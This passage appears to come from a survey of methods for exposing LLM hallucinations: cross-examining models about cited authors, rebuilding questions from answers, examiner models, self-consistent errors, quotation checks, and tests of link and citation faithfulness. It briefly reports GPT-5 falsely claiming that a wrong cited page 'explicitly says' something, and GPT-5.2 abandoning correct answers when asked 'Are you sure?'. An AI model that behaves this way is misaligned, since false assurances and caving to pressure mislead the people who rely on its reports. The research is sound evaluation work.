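Yang and Jia traced this to the models' activations. A classifier trained on unrelated true and false answers was much better at predicting whether a model would retract an answer than whether the answer was correct. When they shifted the activations towards the pattern for false answers, the models retracted more than 70% of their answers, including correct ones. Retraction therefore depends on an internal signal present when the model answers, which often conflicts with what the model can state when asked a separate question.

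Other errors occur because the model doesn't know the answer. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tries to distinguish these from cases where a model knows the answer but withholds it. The method shows a model several candidate answers and uses its activations to detect which one it recognises as correct. Across eight models, it identified the correct answer for 70% to 87% of items the models knew and 28% to 40% of items they didn't, with chance at 25%. Accuracy stayed high when a model hid an answer it knew, but fell to the level for unknown items after researchers removed the knowledge from the model.

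Most users can't read a model's activations, but they can ask an open question about a doubtful claim in a new conversation. If the new answer contradicts the original, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, the model may have repeated the same error.

How often self-checking helps with facts may depend on how well the training text covered them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) trained models on invented facts and found that they were better at checking the facts than at producing them, but only when the facts had appeared neither too rarely nor too often in training. An earlier study found no such advantage on a standard set of factual questions. One plausible explanation is that a model has nothing to check a rarely seen fact against, and already gets a very common one right at the first attempt.

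## Cross-examination: testing a claim with further questions

A user who doubts a claim can ask the model for details that should exist if the claim is true, such as who wrote a paper it cited. If the model has learned about a real paper, it has probably seen the title alongside the authors' names, and it will tend to give the same names in every new conversation. If it invented the paper, it has no real authors to recall and may give different names each time. Unlike Chain-of-Verification, which uses such questions to rewrite an answer, cross-examination only exposes inventions and does not make the model invent less.

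Invented answers can change even when the question stays the same. *Black-Box Hallucination Detection via Consistency Under the Uncertain Expression* (2025) asked models closed-book questions, then changed the prompt so that the models also expressed a level of confidence. Most correct answers stayed the same, while wrong ones often changed.

How far the answers drift depends on how many plausible answers a question has. Suppose a model gives its possible answers with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on. The chance that k separate conversations all produce the same answer is

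p₁^k + p₂^k + …

Asked in three conversations who wrote a paper, a model that names the right authors 90% of the time will give the same answer in all three at least 73% of the time. A model that picks at random from 20 equally plausible authors will do so 0.25% of the time. A model that answers a yes/no question at random will do so 25% of the time, so an open question is a much stricter test. But if an invented title leads the model to name one author 80% of the time, its three answers will match at least 51% of the time, and the invented paper may pass the test.

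### Asking who wrote a paper

Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, took this idea from detectives, who interview witnesses separately and ask open questions. They asked a model three times, in independent sessions, who wrote a given paper. The same model then rated how much each pair of author lists overlapped, from 0 to 100%, and the paper's score was the average. If the model replied that it couldn't find the paper, the overlap counted as zero.

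To illustrate the check with two made-up titles, suppose that "Queue Fairness in Shared Caches" is a real paper by Okoye, Lindt and Sethi, and that a model has invented "Fair Queueing for Elastic Caches". For simplicity, the overlap here is the number of names two lists share, divided by the number of distinct names across both.

| | Real paper | Fabricated paper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First conversation | Okoye, Lindt, Sethi | Marchetti, Dunn |
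| Second conversation | Okoye, Lindt, Sethi | Dunn, Farouk, Weiss |
| Third conversation | Okoye, Lindt | Halvorsen, Ito |
| Overlap of first and second | 3/3 = 100% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Overlap of first and third | 2/3 = 67% | 0% |
| Overlap of second and third | 2/3 = 67% | 0% |
| Average | 78% | 8% |

With a cut-off of 50%, the real paper passes and the fabricated one fails, and the user doesn't need to know who wrote either.

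The check fails when an invented title suggests particular authors. GPT-4 invented a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making*, and in all three sessions it named Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote the real *Introduction to Operations Research*. The consistent answers made the invented book look real. The check also makes a real title look invented when a model has learned the title but not who wrote it.

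Agrawal and colleagues compared this check with asking directly whether the paper exists. They asked the direct question ten times and used the share of "yes" replies as the score. They tried three wordings. The first only asked the question, the second mentioned that a language model had produced the reference, and the third also listed other references for comparison. They tested each model on 1,000 titles it had generated on 200 computing topics, and counted a title as fabricated if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. GPT-4 fabricated 46.8% of its titles, and the rates for five weaker models ranged from 59.6% to 76.7%.

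They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one. The sections on human interviewing used the same measure, on which 0.5 is chance. Asking about authors had no advantage for GPT-4, scoring 0.878 against 0.887 for the best direct question. For ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model, it did better than the direct questions, which tended to fail on plausible titles such as a survey of a well-known topic. Averaging the two kinds of score worked best for every model, though no method worked well on the smaller Llama 2 models. The study plots the trade-off between precision and recall for every cut-off and doesn't recommend one, so there is no single figure for either.

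These scores are for models from 2023, and the check may need changing for newer ones. Topaz and colleagues found that recent models often invent a real paper's later authors, so comparing full author lists would make some real papers look fabricated. Comparing only first authors might work better. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that looking a reference up in an index is more accurate than questioning the model about it, so the technique is more useful for claims that no index covers.

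### Rebuilding the question from the answer

*InterrogateLLM* (Yehuda, Malkiel and colleagues, 2024) tests an answer by reconstructing the question from it. Suppose a user asks who acted in a certain 1995 film, and the model replies with a list of names. The method gives a model that list, along with a few examples of answers followed by their questions, and asks it to write the question that the list answers. The rebuilt question should name the same film if the cast is right, but will probably name a different film, or none in particular, if the cast was invented.

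The method rebuilds the question five times. Another program turns the original question and each rebuilt one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The method then compares the original with each rebuilt question and flags the answer as a hallucination if their average similarity is below 0.91.

Yehuda and colleagues tested GPT-3 and two Llama 2 models on the casts of 3,000 films, the authors and dates of 3,000 books, and the capitals of 181 countries. In their best-known result, for the smaller Llama 2 model on films, 87% of answers counted as hallucinated and the method reached a balanced accuracy of 81%. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on true and false answers, is a sensible choice here because a detector that flagged every answer would be right 87% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

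They report neither precision nor recall, and balanced accuracy can hide many false alarms. Of GPT-3's answers about films, 37% counted as hallucinated, and balanced accuracy was 74%. If the detector did equally well on true and false answers, about 38% of the answers it flagged were in fact correct.

The labelling also partly explains the 87%. An answer counted as hallucinated if the names it shared with the true cast made up less than 80% of all the distinct names in the two lists. The dataset's cast list for *Jumanji* has 26 names, so an answer that gave 20 of them and no others would score 77% and count as hallucinated, even though every name was correct.

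One baseline was SelfCheckGPT, which asks the original question again several times and checks whether the new answers support the first. When the same model both answered and rebuilt the question, InterrogateLLM's AUC on films and books was higher than SelfCheckGPT's in five of six comparisons, but by no more than 0.035. When three models rebuilt the questions, it was higher in all six, by 0.025 to 0.056. Some of the improvement therefore came from using other models rather than from asking the question backwards.

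In many cases, SelfCheckGPT's repeated answers contained the same mistake as the first and so appeared to confirm it. Working backwards from the answer to the question can expose such a mistake, unless the model links the film and the false cast in both directions, which Yehuda and colleagues also observed. It also misses small inventions, because a real cast with one false name added still points to the right film. And it can flag correct answers that fit several questions, such as an author and year that belong to two books.

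*Beyond In-Domain Detection* (Deng, Fang and colleagues, 2026) retested InterrogateLLM on four newer models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. Its average AUC was between 0.65 and 0.70, lower than most of the original results. The tasks were also different, so the lower scores don't establish that the method works less well on newer models. The retest included arithmetic problems, which can't be reconstructed from an answer like "12".

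### An examiner and an examinee

Neither of these methods adapts its questions to what the model has just said, as a lawyer would. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, had one model examine another, or the same model play both parts with different prompts. The procedure has three stages:

1. The examiner receives a claim, such as "The Greek god of marriage is Hera", and writes questions that would test it. The examinee, which made the claim, answers them.
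2. The examiner reads the answers and can ask follow-up questions, for up to five rounds.
3. The examiner decides whether the claim is correct. If it reaches no clear verdict, the claim counts as rejected.

In the Hera example, the examiner asked who the Greek god of marriage was, and the examinee answered Hymenaeus. The examiner then asked about Hymenaeus's role and rejected the original claim.

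The claims were answers to 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets. The table shows results on two of the datasets when GPT-3 examined its own claims. Precision is the share of rejected claims that were false, and recall is the share of false claims that the method rejected.

| Method | TriviaQA precision | TriviaQA recall | PopQA precision | PopQA recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
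| Asking "Are you sure?" | 80.3% | 19.8% | 74.6% | 22.7% |
| Letting the model say "I don't know" | 47.9% | 45.7% | 52.1% | 37.6% |
| The same, with worked examples | 70.6% | 49.7% | 76.9% | 37.7% |
| Probability the model gave its answer | 39.6% | 84.4% | 60.8% | 69.7% |
| One cross-examination | 81.6% | 64.6% | 75.5% | 69.1% |
| Majority of three cross-examinations | 83.1% | 72.1% | 82.2% | 71.4% |

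Asking "Are you sure?" was about as precise as a single cross-examination but caught only about a fifth of the false claims. In 1,000 TriviaQA claims, about 258 of them false, three cross-examinations would catch 186 false claims and reject 38 correct ones, while "Are you sure?" would catch 51 and reject 13. On PopQA, which asks about more obscure subjects, three cross-examinations would reject about a fifth of the correct claims, compared with a twentieth on TriviaQA.

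Cohen and colleagues summarise their results with F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which can make a detector look better than it is when most claims are false. With ChatGPT examining LLaMA-7B's claims on PopQA, the majority version scored 82.5. But 75% of those claims were false, so a program that rejected every claim without asking anything would have scored 85.8.

The paper also attributes a large improvement to follow-up questions, but this is doubtful because it compares the version without follow-ups with the majority vote of three examinations. Compared with one examination, leaving out the follow-ups lowered GPT-3's F1 by between 0.2 and 3.9 points and raised recall on three of the four datasets. Voting seems to account for most of the difference. The follow-ups are still needed to make the three examinations differ, since the researchers introduced variation only there,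 but this is a smaller role than exposing contradictions.

Cohen and colleagues read 96 of the examinations to see what the examiner asked. In about 60%, the examiner rephrased the original question. In most of the successful examinations, it asked about something the claim implied. For example, when the claim was that Ben Affleck directed *The Town*, it asked whether he was known for directing any films. In about 30%, the examiner asked directly for evidence, such as whether any documentation supported a screenwriting credit.

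In about 80% of the cases where examiners accepted a false claim, the examinee had supported it with more false answers. The researchers suggest that the examinee had learned a set of false facts that agreed with one another. But its claim and earlier answers stayed in its context throughout, so it may instead have invented details to fit them, as models do when a user asks them to justify an error. Asking each question in a fresh context would help separate the two explanations, because details invented to fit the claim should then disappear.

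### Instability over a long conversation

More recently, Deng and colleagues measured how unstable a model becomes under prolonged questioning. They used follow-up questions from a prepared list to extend each conversation to a total of 20 answers. Later answers mostly agreed with a true first answer, but the model was more likely to reverse its position, sometimes repeatedly, when the first answer was false.

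To turn this into a score, they trained a small classifier on the model's activations, which estimated how likely each reply was to be false. If s_k is the estimate for turn k, the SpikeScore is the largest value in the conversation of

|s_(k+1) − 2s_k + s_(k−1)|

This picks out sudden reversals. If the estimate goes from 0.2 to 0.9 and back to 0.2, the value is 1.4. If it climbs steadily from 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.8, the value is 0, even though the estimate has risen by 0.6.

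Deng and colleagues trained the classifier on one dataset and tested it on five others. SpikeScore's average AUC was 0.75 to 0.79 across the four models. The same classifier scored about 0.57 when applied only to the first answer, so the follow-up questions accounted for nearly three quarters of the method's advantage over chance on unfamiliar subjects. The best competing method, which also reads activations but doesn't need the extra turns, scored about 0.74 on all four models. On the two smaller models, SpikeScore was almost no better than this method, even with the follow-up questions.

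They also calculated that, under conditions they observed in Llama-3.1-8B, a false answer should have at least a 0.775 chance of getting a higher SpikeScore than a true one. Three of that model's six measured averages were below 0.775, so the bound is not a reliable guide to performance.

Users of commercial chatbots can't compute this score because they can't read the model's activations. For them, a single reversal under questioning is weaker evidence than the whole pattern of answers, because a model can also reverse a true answer. GPT-5.2 often did this when Saadat and Nemzer asked "Are you sure?"

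### Explanations and training data

*Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) uses similar questioning to look for contradictions in the explanations models give for their answers, rather than for false claims. Its program breaks a question and an explanation into short statements, each with a subject, a verb and an object, then writes yes/no questions whose answers should follow from the explanation.

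In one example, a Jewish guest at a charity dinner is donating items for auction and a Sikh guest is handing out flyers, and the question is which of them is giving. The model under test replied that the Jewish guest was giving items and the Sikh guest was giving information, then chose the Sikh guest. The program asked, "Is donating items giving?" The model would have to say no for its explanation to account for its choice.

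Human raters gave full marks to 45.0% of the program's questions, compared with 38.3% for questions from a language model working alone. The program failed to produce a usable question 30% of the time, while the language model failed 6.7% of the time. Among usable questions, 64% of the program's and 41% of the language model's received full marks. These results are for the best version of each method, chosen on the same 20 starting questions, so the figures for both are probably too high. The raters judged whether a question could reveal a contradiction, and Villa and colleagues did not count how many contradictions the questions actually revealed.

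Even a real contradiction would show only that the explanation is unreliable, since the answer could still be right. A consistent explanation could also misdescribe how the model reached its answer.

Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, adapted police interviewing methods more directly. They wanted to find out whether a model's training text had contained information about a particular person or organisation, which matters for privacy and copyright. Each prompt gave a name and a set of clues, mostly other names connected with it, and asked who or what it was. They varied the prompts in five ways:

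- changing the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are, to imitate separate witnesses
- changing the order of the clues, as cognitive interviewers ask witnesses to recall events in a different order
- giving different subsets of the clues
- revealing the clues gradually, as in the strategic use of evidence
- replacing a clue with a false one, after the false-evidence ploys of the Reid technique, a confession-seeking method that critics blame for false confessions

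The researchers used fixed prompts instead of live dialogue because one early error could send a conversation off course. A classifier then used the similarity of the replies to predict whether the person appeared in the model's training data. In tests on OpenLLaMA-7B, changing the order of the clues worked best, with a balanced accuracy of 93.0% for people and an AUC of up to 0.97. All the methods did worse on organisations.

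The design of the test probably helped the classifier. Zhu and Yang took the real people from Wikipedia, with clues from each person's own page. They invented the others by joining halves of two names and taking each clue from a different, randomly chosen page. Twenty clues about cricket will lead a model to describe a cricketer every time, whether or not the name was in its training data, while twenty unrelated clues could lead to a different description each time. The classifier may therefore have partly detected how well the clues fitted together. Inventing people with coherent sets of clues would make the test harder and fairer.

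If the method passed such a test, it would also help expose fabrication. A model that has never seen a person's name can only guess at their biography, so detecting unfamiliar names would show which answers need checking.

### Errors that stay the same

All of these methods have trouble with self-consistent errors, which are false answers that a model repeats each time. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two models a multiple-choice question about treating a pregnant woman tested for Lyme disease, and shuffled the options several times. Llama3-8B changed its answer with the order, which would alert anyone who asked twice. The version trained to follow instructions chose tetracycline every time, despite the drug's known risks in pregnancy.

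They ran similar tests on 16 older open models and several datasets. On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, the models often gave different answers when the order of the options changed. Llama2-13B-Chat did so on about 60% of the questions, though its overall accuracy barely changed. On TruthfulQA, which covers popular misconceptions and so resembles Koriat and Goldsmith's deceptive questions, most of the errors stayed the same.

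Ganesh and colleagues conclude that common hallucination detectors measure consistency and not correctness, but their results support a weaker claim. On TruthfulQA, none of the four detectors gave significantly different average scores to right and wrong answers, but all four separated stable answers from unstable ones. On Med-HALT, three of the four also distinguished right answers from wrong ones. On a third dataset, a detector modelled on SelfCheckGPT distinguished right from wrong more clearly than stable from unstable. Consistency indicates correctness fairly well when models guess, but poorly when they have learned a misconception.

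Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured how common these errors are. They took each model's most likely answer and 15 random samples, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 had the same meaning. This definition is strict, because a model that gives a certain wrong answer 90% of the time will produce it 15 times in a row only about a fifth of the time. But the researchers also sampled at a temperature of 0.5, which makes likely answers more likely. If a model chooses between two words with probabilities of 80% and 20% at a temperature of 1, the probabilities at 0.5 are 94% and 6%. Some of the errors counted as self-consistent would therefore vary at a higher temperature.

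In both the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors, or even slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the errors in larger models, and checking whether an answer stays the same becomes less useful for telling the remaining errors from correct answers. The largest of these models had 72 billion weights, so the trend may not continue in the much stronger models of late 2026.

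The next table compares two ways of detecting errors across four models and two datasets. One method measures how much repeated answers vary in meaning, and the other asks the model whether its answer is true and uses the probability it gives to "True".

| Method | AUC on errors that vary | AUC on self-consistent errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Variation between repeated answers | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.36 to 0.54 |
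| Asking whether the answer is true | 0.67 to 0.85 | 0.53 to 0.75 |

The poor result for variation follows largely from the definition of self-consistent errors. These errors don't vary and some correct answers do, so this detector will often rate the errors as safer than those answers. The more useful finding is that the direct question did better on these errors. This may be why Agrawal and colleagues got their best results by combining "Who wrote it?" with "Does it exist?", since each question can detect fabrications that the other misses.

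Tan and colleagues only repeated one question, so their results don't show that cross-examination fails as badly as repetition does. A model may give the same false answer every time and still contradict it when asked about something the answer implies. The examinee that named Hera as the god of marriage gave the right name as soon as the examiner asked an open question. Cross-examination fails completely only when the related answers are wrong in a way that fits the claim.

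A second model can catch some of the errors that the first repeats. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. On the rest, Llama could have been right, made a different error or given varying answers. Any of these would produce a disagreement, which gives the user a reason to check.

Tan and colleagues built a detector that feeds one model's answer to another and uses classifiers trained on the activations of both. For Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on science questions, adding a 3-billion-weight Llama model raised the AUC from 0.825 to 0.845, and adding a 70-billion-weight one raised it to 0.879. With a 72-billion-weight model from Qwen's own family, the best combination used only the larger model's activations, which amounts to having the larger model grade the smaller one's answers. Someone already using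 the strongest available model has no stronger model to check it with, but the gain from the 3-billion-weight model suggests that a weaker checker can still help.

### What carries over from interviews with people

Further questions help expose a model's fabrication only if the model can't guess the answers from the claim itself. Unanticipated questions are meant to catch people by surprise, but a model doesn't rehearse, so surprise makes no difference. Asking who wrote an invented operations research textbook fails because the title suggests two famous authors, much as asking a lying pair what they did at the restaurant fails because they have agreed on a story. A better question asks for something the title doesn't suggest. Agrawal and colleagues propose the year or place of publication, but point out that a real paper can appear online first and in a journal later, so truthful answers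 may differ too. Any question obscure enough to expose every fabrication will also lead the model to answer incorrectly about some real papers.

Consistency may be better evidence about a model than about a person. Yehuda and colleagues introduce their method by observing that people tend to be inconsistent when they lie. Research on repeated interviews only partly supports this, since liars can repeat their earlier statements. A model in a fresh context has no earlier statements to repeat. This advantage disappears if the questioner stays in the original conversation, where the model can repeat its earlier answers.

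Parkhouse and Ormerod's interviewers had to judge answers while thinking of the next question. An examiner model avoids this difficulty because it has the whole transcript when it decides, but it still fails to reach a clear verdict in 9% to 15% of cases.

The human experiments mostly concern people who know the truth and hide it, and cross-examination seems to work better on models in that position too. Cohen and colleagues had GPT-3 write deliberately false answers, then cross-examined it on them. By majority vote, the examiner rejected 98.5% of these falsehoods on TriviaQA, compared with 72.1% of GPT-3's genuine errors. The difference was smaller on PopQA (88.0% against 71.4%), and on one of the four datasets the genuine errors were slightly easier to catch. Some of the deliberate falsehoods were absurd, such as placing Scotland's highest village in the French Alps, which may have made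 them easier to reject. But a model that has learned the truth can also contradict its false claim with a correct answer, while a model that has learned nothing about the subject has only guesses that may contradict each other.

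## Demanding quotations from supplied documents

When the user supplies a document, a program can easily check every quotation against it. This check works whether or not the model responds to the threat of being checked, whereas the verifiability approach depends on a suspect's fear that an investigator will check.

### Matching and support

The full procedure has four steps:

1. The model copies out the passages that bear on the question, or returns an empty list if it finds none.
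2. It answers from those passages alone and marks which passage supports each claim.
3. A program searches the document for each passage, character by character.
4. A person or a second model reads the passage in context and decides whether it supports the claim.

Extraction comes first so that the copied passages can influence the answer. Passages copied out afterwards can only be chosen to fit it. The empty list gives the model a way to abstain. The extraction prompt in *ACL-Verbatim* (2026), which describes a question-answering system for research, forbids paraphrasing or adding to the original text and requires an empty array for any document with nothing relevant. A model can still break these rules, so the third step remains necessary.

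The search should ignore differences in line breaks, hyphenation and quotation mark style, which often change when software extracts text from a PDF, but it shouldn't ignore changes in wording. It should also require a minimum quotation length, since a two-word quotation will match something in almost any long document.

This search catches errors that a database of cases would miss. Verma (2026), in *Is this Citation on Point?*, describes a real court filing that cited an existing case, *Zubulake v. UBS Warburg*, with the correct volume and page, but attributed to it the statement that the duty to supervise "is nondelegable". Those words do not appear in the opinion.

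A quotation can also pass the search and still fail to support the claim. Suppose a staff handbook contains the sentence "Employees may carry over five days of leave if their manager agrees by 1 December." A model answers that everyone can carry over five days, and quotes "Employees may carry over five days of leave". The program finds those words in the handbook, so the quotation passes, but it leaves out the condition that the manager must agree. A checker who sees only the quotation will probably accept the claim, so the fourth step requires the surrounding text.

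### How well models judge support

Verma tested how well models perform that fourth step, using real citations from US court opinions and legal briefs and corrupting some of them. The easiest corruption substituted a case from an unrelated document, and the hardest changed only the page number. Fourteen model configurations read each paragraph containing a citation and the text of the cited page, then judged whether the page supported the point.

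The models caught 93% to 100% of the unrelated cases, but only 37% to 61% of the wrong pages in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Another page of the same opinion usually discusses the same dispute in the same vocabulary, and the models often accepted this similarity as support. Some of the apparent misses may have been correct judgements, because three legal analysts who labelled a sample agreed with the intended labels only 84% to 88% of the time.

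In one case, GPT-5 accepted a quotation about analysing statements in context and claimed that the cited page "explicitly says" something similar, although the page was about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 gave a false assurance of this kind for about two thirds of the wrong pages it accepted. The prompt had asked for a rationale, so here a demand for evidence led the checker itself to fabricate.

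When GPT-5 failed to notice that a citation with a quotation gave the wrong page, the quoted words were absent from that page 92% of the time. A text search would have flagged all of these cases. It would also flag some valid citations, because lawyers shorten quotations with ellipses and alter them with brackets, but a person can resolve those quickly. The text search should therefore run first, and the model should judge only whether the words found on the page support the claim.

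Verma also tried a stricter prompt that told the models to look for the quoted words and not to accept a page just because it was on the right topic. The table shows results for five of the configurations on court opinions.

| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, stricter prompt | Valid citations flagged, stricter prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
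| GPT-5.4, with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

Verma concludes that the stricter prompt makes models more suspicious but not more selective. That fits the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash but not those for Claude Opus 4.6. With the stricter prompt, Opus caught 15 percentage points more of the wrong pages and flagged only 1 point more of the valid citations.

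False alarms matter because most citations are valid. Suppose 100 of 1,000 citations point to the wrong page. With the stricter prompt, GPT-5 would catch about 69 of them and flag about 152 of the 900 valid ones, so more than two thirds of its warnings would be false. Claude Opus 4.6 would catch about 52 and flag about 46 valid ones. A lawyer with time to read only 100 pages might prefer Opus, even though it would miss nearly half of the errors.

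### "Only from this text"

Anthropic recommends asking Claude for word-for-word quotations before the answer when a document is long. The reasoning is good, but there is little published evidence that this works, and the closest experiments don't isolate the effect of quoting first. A proper test would give the same models the same documents, vary only whether they quote first, quote afterwards or don't quote at all, and count wrong answers and invented quotations separately.

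Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026), in *Not All Needles Are Found*, tested an instruction telling models not to go beyond the text. They planted invented facts in Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine*, so the models could not have learned them in training. Each quiz had 30 questions. Some asked for a planted fact, some required an inference from the facts, and some asked about things the text didn't mention.

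Both prompts told the models to answer from the story, making an inference if necessary. The second prompt added a rule to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" when the text didn't contain the information, ending with "Don't make it up." The experiment therefore measures the effect of this added rule, not of restricting a model to the text. The table gives the share of correct responses under the first prompt, then the second, averaged over 100 combinations of text length and position of the facts.

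| Model | Planted facts | Inferences | Questions the text can't answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98.4% → 98.0% | 98.5% → 98.9% | 86.5% → 87.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.4% → 90.3% | 95.8% → 92.1% | 74.1% → 89.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% → 78.8% | 58.5% → 58.0% | 83.2% → 82.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 99.4% → 98.7% | 93.6% → 94.0% | 86.7% → 91.2% |

The added rule made a large difference only to GPT-5 mini, which invented much less but also overlooked more facts that were in the documents. DeepSeek also invented less and overlooked almost no additional facts, and the other two models barely changed. GPT-5 mini graded all the answers, including its own, but a person who regraded 60 of them gave the same grade on 59.

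Whether GPT-5 mini's trade is worthwhile depends on how often the text lacks the answer. Let u be the share of questions that the text can't answer. The rule gains 15.7 points on those questions and loses an average of 4.9 points on the others, so it increases the total number of correct responses if

15.7u > 4.9(1 − u)

which holds when u is above about 24%. When the text filled the model's whole context window (the maximum it can process at once), the rule gained 17 points and lost an average of 18.5, so u would have to exceed 52%. This treats an invention and a missed fact as equally harmful. A user who considers inventions worse would accept the rule at a lower u.

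This is a reason to find the relevant sections of a long document before asking GPT-5 mini to be strict. Otherwise, "not mentioned" may mean only that the model missed the passage.

### Right answers with the wrong passage

A model can also answer correctly but cite the wrong part of the document. In *CiteVQA*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this with 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs averaging 41 pages. The models saw images of the pages. They had to answer each question and give the coordinates of a box around the paragraph, table or figure that supported the answer.

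The researchers hid one element at a time from a strong model and marked the element as crucial if the model could no longer answer correctly. A response earned credit only if its answer scored at least 4 out of 5 and its evidence passed either of two tests. The boxes had to cover at least 60% of the crucial elements, or a judge model had to rate the evidence's relevance at 4 or more.

| Model | Average answer score, out of 100 | Good answer with good evidence |
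| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

Qwen3.6-Plus answered almost as well as Gemini but earned credit less than a quarter as often, so scoring only the answers would have hidden the main difference between them. The difference between the two columns isn't exactly the share of good answers with bad evidence, because the first column averages partial scores.

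Ma and colleagues concluded that the models were citing the wrong evidence rather than drawing imprecise boxes around the right evidence. Boxes on the wrong page or around the wrong element accounted for 35% to 52% of failures, while imprecise boxes accounted for 1% to 5%.

Liu, Zhang and Xiao (2026), in *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels*, cast doubt on this conclusion for open models. They gave six such models 719 of the questions and compared coordinates with verbatim quotations as evidence. For the quotations, software divided each page into blocks and a search program matched each quotation to the most similar block. Between 82% and 97% of correct answers lacked adequate evidence when the models gave coordinates, compared with 39% to 65% when they gave quotations.

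Many of these models could therefore identify the evidence in words but not in coordinates, though Gemini 3.1 Pro did well with coordinates. This is a good reason to ask for quotations instead of locations, at least from models without special training in locating things on a page. Page numbers may present the same problem, as Liu and colleagues found them too unreliable to use in the search.

However, the quotations did not improve the answers. Answer scores changed by no more than 2.3 points for five of the models and fell by 6.2 for the sixth. The quotations let a reader find the evidence more often, which helped expose fabrication but did not prevent it. Even that benefit didn't depend entirely on the quotations, because when the researchers searched with the question and the model's answer instead, they found the necessary evidence about as often, and more often for three of the six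 models.

The matching method also has a serious weakness for catching fabrication. It assigns every quotation to some block, so an invented quotation leads the reader to a plausible part of the document instead of being flagged. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest rejecting matches with low similarity. Exact matching avoids the problem but fails when a model paraphrases slightly, and searching for the words alone scored 5 to 14 points lower than their method. A reasonable compromise would be to find the passage with the flexible search, then show the reader every word where the quotation differs.

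### Search tools and broken links

Commercial products that search for sources before answering still make these errors. Magesh and colleagues tested legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that they hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers, counting both false statements of law and misgrounded citations.

When a model cites the open web, even the source may not exist. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested the links that ten systems gave in response to 100 research questions. Eight were models with web search, and two were deep-research agents, which search repeatedly and write long reports. If a link didn't open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of web pages. They classed the link as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated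 if it didn't.

Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of links failed to open, and 3% to 13% counted as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues call the second range a lower bound, but it could also be too high, because a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as hallucinated.

The two deep-research agents together had a hallucination rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the search models. The higher rate is mostly due to Gemini 2.5 Pro's deep-research version, which supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and had a rate of 13.3%. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the search models. The difference between the two agents' reports was larger than the difference in their rates, because Gemini's agent also gave more links. It gave 113 per question, about 15 of them hallucinated, while OpenAI's gave 41, with between one and two hallucinated.

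The researchers then gave three newer models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers to 435 questions. Before correction, 16.0% of GPT-5.1's links failed, along with 6.1% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 4.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Afterwards, the program confirmed fewer than 2% of each model's links as broken but couldn't classify another 10% to 20%, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same checks but kept proposing links that the program had already rejected.

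Here demanding evidence did prevent fabrication in the final answer, because the model received the result of a real check and could act on it. But the program tests only whether a page opens, so a model can pass by replacing an invented link with any working one. The experiment did not measure whether the replacement pages supported the claims.

### Citations chosen after the answer

A model's citations can be post-rationalised, meaning they play no part in producing the answer, even when the model processes the documents first. It may produce the answer from its training and then cite a document that agrees.

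*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model asked for the capital of Germany. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) One document states that the capital is Berlin, and another that Berlin has the best nightlife. A model that can answer without the documents might cite the first, which supports the answer, or the second, merely because it contains the word "Berlin". A reader can't tell from a citation to the first document whether the model relied on it.

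Wallat and colleagues propose two tests. If someone changes the relevant fact in the cited document, the model should change its answer or rely on different evidence. If someone adds an irrelevant document, the citations should stay the same as long as the answer does.

The researchers ran a version of the second test on Command R+, a model Cohere had trained to answer from documents. The model first answered questions taken from real Google searches, using five retrieved passages for each. The researchers then took a short phrase it had cited a passage for, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of another passage. When they asked the question again, the model repeated the phrase in 63% to 70% of cases. They counted how often it now cited the altered passage for the phrase.

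| Passage that received the phrase | Share of altered passages cited |
| --- | --- |
| Random | 12% |
| Relevant, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

The widely repeated figure that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised comes from this experiment. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) credits it to a 2026 paper by Dassen and colleagues and applies it to retrieval systems in general, but the figure is based on one model and one set of questions, and comes from the middle row of this table.

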